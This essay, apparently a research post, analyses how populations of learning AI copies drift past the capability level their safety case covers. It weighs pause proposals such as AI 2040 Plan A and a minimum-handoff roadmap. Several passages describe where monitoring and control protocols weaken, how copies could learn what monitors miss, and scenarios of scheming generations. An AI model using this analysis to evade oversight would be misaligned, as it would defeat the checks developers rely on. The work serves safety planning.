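Outside reviewers with full access could tell a company how far its population had drifted. The company would still have to know whether its plan could tolerate the drift. For a plan that depends on staying near human level, a fairly simple argument suggests that it could not:

1. Research that takes months requires the copies to keep what they learn.
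2. What they keep raises their general ability.
3. The gains pool, so the population learns much faster than one copy would.
4. Re-testing is too slow or too weak to keep up.
5. The safety case holds only near the vetted level.

If all five premises are true, the safety case will no longer cover a population that has worked for months. Developers then have to either stop the copies from learning, which means giving up much of the research, or give up on keeping them at human parity.

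### Where the argument can fail

Copies might not need to remember anything if people carry the knowledge from one set of copies to the next. A lead scientist could start fresh copies each morning, brief them, collect their results in the evening and decide what the next day's copies need to know. Human laboratories work a little like this, since students leave every few years and the head of the laboratory remembers what they tried.

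The copies may produce more lessons than people can pass on. Ten thousand copies running at thirty times human speed do 300,000 researcher-days of work in a day. If every 100 researcher-days produce one lesson worth passing on, that makes 3,000 lessons a day. A staff of 100 who can each understand and pass on ten a day would cover a third of them. The staff could ask the copies to write the summaries, but then the copies would be keeping their own notes again, with people only signing off on them. Briefings written by people also make copies more capable, so this arrangement only slows drift to the speed at which people can follow the work. It does let the staff leave out lessons such as how to get around a permission. Developers with ten years to work might accept that pace, but a company six months ahead of its rivals probably would not.

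The copies' learning may also stay narrow, but narrow learning could still undermine a safety case. Lessons from web browsing carried over only modestly to unfamiliar websites, and the methods in Anthropic's automated alignment study did not make small models more capable in general. However, a safety case usually depends on a few skills, and safety research exercises several of them. Copies learn what monitors miss by testing them for months, and how deception succeeds by building deceptive models to study. Such knowledge might not raise a copy's scores in mathematics or biology, but it could still remove the developer's reason for thinking that the copy could not get past the monitoring. The premise about general ability is therefore stronger than necessary, because the argument requires only that the copies' learning raise some ability that must stay low for the safety case to hold.

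The third premise, on pooling, fails if every copy learns the same things. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent observations a set of correlated ones is worth, and it gives a rough idea of the effect. If the lessons of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then *N* copies are worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent learners. With ρ at 0.1, 10,000 copies are worth about ten, and a million more would not take the figure above ten.

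A developer can't rely too heavily on redundancy among the copies, because it also removes much of the reason for running so many. If the developer wants them to do thousands of different things, it will give them different problems, and they will learn different things. Ideally, the copies would produce different results but develop the same skills. For example, two copies might study different honesty tests and learn the same lessons about designing experiments. That seems plausible for general working habits, but less so for specialised skills like breaking into a particular kind of system.

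Re-testing could speed up along with everything else, since copies can write test tasks, run a sandbox and score the results. But a failure that appears only after a population has worked for three weeks takes about three weeks to find. Copies of one model also share blind spots. Suppose a tester catches 90% of dangerous changes. A second tester whose mistakes are independent would raise this to 99%. If no copy of the model can detect half of the changes the first tester misses, a second copy would raise it only to 94.5%, and adding more copies could never raise it above 95%. Testers built by another developer would help more. Using copies of the original snapshot as testers avoids trusting a population that nobody has vetted since it changed, but those testers fall further behind as the population improves.

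The remaining option is a margin. A developer could try to show that the safety case would still hold if the copies were two doublings more capable, meaning able to complete tasks four times as long. At a quarter of a doubling a month, this margin would last eight months. The copies would have to start well below the highest level the safety case could support, for example with projects of about a week if it could support month-long ones. The margin is also hard to verify without building the more capable system, though human attackers with extra time and inside knowledge could serve as a rough substitute.

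Despite this argument, a developer may still be able to hold the copies at human parity. It can let people decide what the copies remember, start the copies below parity, and stop the learning whenever testing falls behind. These measures take time, and published plans differ greatly in how much time they allow.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The slowest of these plans is *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the earlier scenario *AI 2027*. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the plan's aim as delaying superintelligence to 2040. The project recommends the scenario but does not predict that it will happen. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the US and Chinese governments.

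Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text of Plan A, describes its stages in a personal account, *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments agree to track nearly all AI chips and move them into data centres that the other side can inspect. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a shared ceiling, which the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of top human geniuses. They then run millions to billions of copies on alignment and many other problems, and hand final authority over matters such as nuclear weapons to aligned AIs around 2040.

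Plan A pauses at top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI that outperforms top human experts. Each copy at this level is already somewhat above human parity, and a population of billions of copies is far above it. Plan A therefore needs the population to stay under a capability ceiling for years, but doesn't need it to remain strictly human-level.

#### Two months or five years

By the authors' own figures, stopping at this level would be hard. Their default trajectory, in which nobody slows down, goes from TED-AI to superintelligence in two months. A pause from 2035 to 2040 would last thirty times as long. To cover no more than a quarter of the gap during the pause, the population's capabilities would have to advance at less than 1% of their default speed.

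That comparison is harsh on Plan A, because the default trajectory has companies using their copies to build better AI as fast as they can, which the pause is meant to prevent. Computing power also matters a great deal in Plan A's model. Alexander reports the plan's calculation that a secret project with the 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. No experiment has measured how fast a population would still improve if it had plenty of computing power, years of research to do and no permission to build a better model.

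One reader of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of responses, thinks capabilities would obviously drift too fast for the plan to keep AIs at human parity. In this reader's view, millions of AIs at the level of top experts could not work for years without producing superintelligence, which would arrive within a few years of the plan's start. The objection has force against a pause that relies on everyone choosing not to improve the models, but less against one with inspectors in the data centres, because some ways of improving the models leave traces that inspectors can see.

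#### What the pause can stop

Retraining is the most visible way to improve a population, and Plan A has good tools for detecting it. During a temporary halt early in the deal, inspectors would verify that data centres are running existing models and not training new ones. The same technique could enforce the later pause, and would probably protect Plan A against drift in the weights better than any measure a single company could adopt on its own.

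Capability gains from notes and tools are much harder to catch by watching for training runs. When a copy saves a useful program to a shared library, no training takes place, and the activity looks like ordinary work. Regulators would need to see what the library contains and regularly test copies that can use it.

Better algorithms fall somewhere between the two. The plan tries to make most progress before the pause come from larger training runs, because governments can limit or destroy chips but cannot take back an idea. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project says that some algorithmic progress will continue, that its model allows for this, and that solving alignment is probably impossible without producing some as a side effect. The project thus comes close to conceding the premise that useful research raises ability. A better algorithm need not make the running copies more capable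 if companies use it to train an equally capable model with less compute. But if the deal later collapses, superintelligence will take less time to reach, so leaving the pause becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts.

Limits on computing power could also reduce the gains from better algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a paper that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Using the Transformer was equivalent to a sixfold increase in computing power in training runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, and a 28-fold increase at about 10¹⁷. If many improvements help mainly at larger scales, capping the size of training runs would remove much of their value. A cap would do little about lessons stored as text, however, and Plan A also involves building a great many data centres before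 the pause.

#### Pooling by treaty

Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms, but not their models' weights. This policy, called total research transparency, lets outsiders notice dangerous methods and gives companies less reason to race for discoveries they cannot keep to themselves. It also means that if one company's copies find a better way to search a shared memory, every other population in the world can adopt it within days. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement reports that Romeo Dean, who worked on the plan, has since agreed on a podcast that regulation must be the main way to slow algorithmic progress.

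Another reader's story shows how regulators might fail. An Indian company publishes a paper about a training dataset that made its model smoother to use. Academics feel that the model has also become smarter, although standard benchmarks don't show it, and they think the paper is too vague for anyone to fully reconstruct the method. By the time American regulators make progress with their Indian counterparts, companies in Europe and America have probably copied something like it. Then signs of scheming begin to increase, and the president has to persuade other leaders to withdraw something that everybody uses, while also dealing with a war and a fisheries conference. The reader guesses that this kind of oversight could slow progress by at most a factor of two. That figure is only an intuition, but the story is believable because each step looks too small to be worth a diplomatic crisis.

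#### The safety case during the pause

Plan A's safety case for the paused population rests mainly on *control*, which means preventing AIs from doing serious harm even if they want to. Some control measures should hold up well under drift. Alexander describes data centres with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. A copy that gets better at hacking cannot speed up the connection, though it might find another way out. Other measures depend on the copies staying at the capability level that was vetted. Researchers study how well deliberately misaligned models hack and manipulate people, then make sure that those abilities would not be enough to escape. That finding becomes less reliable as the copies improve. Monitoring by AIs from other companies and countries falls between these two kinds of measure, because those monitors have different blind spots but may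 also fall behind the copies.

The AI Futures Project told a sceptical reader that the world should pause at a lower capability level if control fails below the level of top experts, and that the scenario would last longer if alignment takes more than a couple of years. Pausing at a lower level is a sensible response to drift because it adds a margin, but a longer pause makes drift worse because the population has more time to learn. Plan A would allow the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment stayed unsolved.

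On balance, Plan A can survive drift, but only if regulators apply the ceiling to whole populations, including their libraries and tools, and suspend learning when a population nears it. They would have time to do this because nobody would be racing. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, describe the aim as roughly a decade of slower, transparent development. Most of the objections to the five-premise argument are much stronger if there is a decade available rather than a few months.

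### A pause at the lowest level fit for handover

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2040, have written a roadmap for a company that gets no such deal. It is a supplement to AI 2040, and they call it a very rough draft. The company is responsible and in the lead, but a competitor will overtake it within one to twelve months. They say that takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of this situation, and they do not claim that their plan makes it safe.

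The company keeps increasing capability until it reaches *Min-H*, short for minimum handoff. This is the lowest level of general ability at which AIs could take over the whole job of making their successors safe, if they were aligned and improved in some narrow ways. The company then stops increasing general ability and uses most of its lead to work on alignment and make the AIs better at safety work. At the end of the pause, it hands the job over to them.

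The company would stop at Min-H because more capable AIs speed up safety work, but the risk grows beyond that point. A second threshold, *Max-C*, marks the most capable AI that the company can still control with reasonable effort. If Max-C is well above Min-H, the gap between them leaves room for drift. If control fails before Min-H, there is no such margin, and under the roadmap the company would generally accept some extra risk in the earlier stages to leave more time for work on the handover.

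Greenblatt and Larsen do foresee drift. They warn that their tests could be unrepresentative if online learning shifts the AIs' capabilities and leads to failures, possibly including scheming. They also mention "weird memetic pressures", which fits the earlier worry about goals that spread through shared notes. They propose making the tests as close as possible to real use, and holding back some tests drawn from a different range of situations to see whether good behaviour carries over.

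#### Drawing the line around narrow improvements

The pause allows improvements that "don't augment general abilities". Whether anyone can tell these apart from the rest depends on what the AIs lack.

Some improvements look easy to keep narrow. An AI that knows how to review an experiment but gives up too early needs more persistence, and one that overstates its findings needs better calibration. Both changes mainly affect what the AI tends to do. Learning one laboratory's file formats and software is also fairly narrow. The hard case, and the one Greenblatt and Larsen worry about most, is conceptual research on open-ended, hard-to-check questions in fields such as AI safety and philosophy. Better judgement about which argument is sound, or which experiment would settle a question, would help with nearly any research, including research on making AI more capable. Greenblatt and Larsen acknowledge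 that a decent fraction of the improvements they have in mind may be undesirable on balance because they could also raise other capabilities.

A company could turn the line into a measurement. Suppose that each point of improvement in safety research brings τ points of improvement in general ability, that the AIs need *S* more points in safety research, and that general ability can rise by at most *m* points. The improvement is acceptable only if

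τ ≤ *m*/*S*

If the AIs are 20 points short and the company can tolerate a rise of five points, τ can be at most 0.25. The company could estimate τ from a small trial and abandon any method that exceeded this limit. But the trial would be least reliable for conceptual research, where it matters most, because such research has no answer key and the company might not recognise an improvement. A method could also have a low τ on average while sharply raising one dangerous skill, so each dangerous skill needs its own limit.

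The line exists for some improvements but probably not for the most valuable ones. This damages the company's plan less than it would damage Plan A, because the company intends to hold capability at this level for only a few months and then let it rise. Drift becomes dangerous mainly if it makes the AIs that the company hands over to different from the ones evaluators tested. The company can prevent that by freezing a snapshot at the end of the pause, testing it together with its memory and tools, and handing over to exactly that snapshot. The final test would use up some of the lead, and a company with two months of lead left might be tempted to rely on the tests it ran at the start.

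### Small tested steps

Generation-by-generation plans, like the sequence of agents that Bowkis and colleagues describe, let capability rise in small, tested steps rather than trying to keep it at human parity. A slow, continuous rise within a generation might seem to help, because it splits one large step into many small ones.

Whether it helps depends on what the next model inherits. Suppose that the plan allows steps of half a doubling, and that Agent 3's copies gain 0.3 doublings from their own notes while they work on Agent 4:

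| | Agent 4 starts from the tested Agent 3 | Agent 4 also inherits what the copies learned |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training adds | 0.5 doublings | 0.5 doublings |
| Agent 4 above the tested Agent 3 | 0.5 doublings | 0.8 doublings |
| Agent 4 above the population assessing it | 0.2 doublings | 0.5 doublings |

In the middle column, drift is useful because the assessors have caught up with most of the step and Agent 4 is no more capable than the plan intended. In the right-hand column, the assessors are still half a doubling behind, and the gap between one tested system and the next has grown to 0.8 doublings. Companies have strong commercial reasons to be in the right-hand column. They can return to the limit by cutting the planned training to 0.2 doublings, but only if they have measured the drift.

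The middle column also has a problem. Agent 4 now has more capable assessors, but nobody has checked whether they are still honest. The plan relies on every generation being trustworthy. If each test leaves a 1% chance that a generation is secretly untrustworthy, the chance that all ten generations are trustworthy is about 90%. If unchecked learning between tests adds 2 percentage points to that risk each time, the chance falls to about 74%. These numbers assume that the risks are independent and that later generations never discover an earlier failure, so the real effect could be smaller. It could also be larger, because a dishonest generation would be assessing the next one.

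Drift also takes some control of the pace away from the developer. If capabilities were fixed, they would not advance until the developer released Agent 4. But a population that gains a quarter of a doubling every month advances by the equivalent of a full step in two months, even if the developer trains nothing. Carlsmith states the underlying requirement in a later essay on *capability restraint*, his term for slowing or stopping the growth of AI capabilities. At each stage of AI development, people need enough time to make sure the next stage's AIs will not destroy humanity, even when AIs do most of the alignment work. If the population drifts into the next stage, people lose some of that time without anyone having decided to move on.

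Plans that raise capability in small steps cope with drift better than plans with a fixed ceiling, provided that someone reassesses the copies after each half-doubling of drift, as they would assess a new agent. Drift then makes the rise in capability more continuous. With testing only at releases, drift makes the steps larger.

### Stopping earlier or handing over sooner

Drift gives some support to the view that developers should stop well before AI can do research by itself, because there would then be no large population of AI researchers to drift. Under the alternative that AI 2040 calls Plan S, developers would stop making frontier AIs more capable for several years or decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people have developed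 adequate safeguards.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a further reason in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). He expects humans working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be to back off from superintelligence built with anything like modern methods, and he doubts that people would listen. But he thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. A population that was visibly getting harder to test could be such evidence.

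The main objection to Plan S is that treaties end. Alexander notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, and that the START arms control treaties lasted a few decades before they lapsed. If a pause ends with alignment no further along, the race resumes where it stopped. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested destroying the chip factories and the machines needed to rebuild them, so that a restart would take 10 to 20 years. The project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more if nobody else had many, especially after one or two tenfold improvements in algorithms. So even Plan S allows a form of drift, because knowledge of how to build better systems grows while the running systems stay the same.

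Greenblatt and Larsen draw the opposite conclusion from the difficulty of holding capability at a fixed level. They argue that once AIs can do all the relevant work, they will manage what follows more competently than humans, partly because they work so much faster. Each extra month of holding reduces the company's lead and gives the copies more time to change. The case for handing over depends on what Greenblatt calls a *basin of good deference*. AIs are in the basin if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. Their judgement would then improve as their capability rose, and drift would largely correct itself. If the AIs start outside the basin, each generation could be worse than the last.

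Drift is a poor reason to hand over early, because nobody knows how to measure the edge of the basin and a mistaken handover may be impossible to undo. Evaluators who can't keep track of a population over six months have little basis for confidence about how it will change after humans stop supervising it. The stronger reason is competition, since a less careful company may do something worse. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies in practice to increase capability too quickly and hand over without a deliberate decision, as people become too slow to follow events. Drift makes that more likely, because the population can become too capable to supervise without anyone starting a new training run.

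Carlsmith falls between these camps. He thinks a wiser civilisation would use a lot of restraint as AI approached transformative power, and he wants governments and companies at least to "build the brakes" so they can slow down if the evidence calls for it. A single company with a lead can slow down, but only for as long as the lead lasts. Agreements among many developers can provide more time, but they risk concentrating power or giving ground to authoritarian governments. He disagrees with people who would abandon technical safety work to campaign for restraint. He also points out that all these plans are meant to leave time for alignment research, so a workable pause has to permit that research while preventing capability research. This is difficult in a population of learning copies, where the same activity can be both.

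Drift affects whether a pause between rivals would last. Carlsmith argues that racing is not always the best reply to a cautious rival. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if one's own country wins a race, 60% if the other country wins, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that believes its rival is holding back then has good reason to hold back too. Drift weakens that belief, because a rival's AI population could be improving every week while its chips, weights and official training runs comply with the treaty. Inspectors would need to be able to test the other side's population with its accumulated notes and tools, and both governments would have to let them read what their most valuable researchers had written down.
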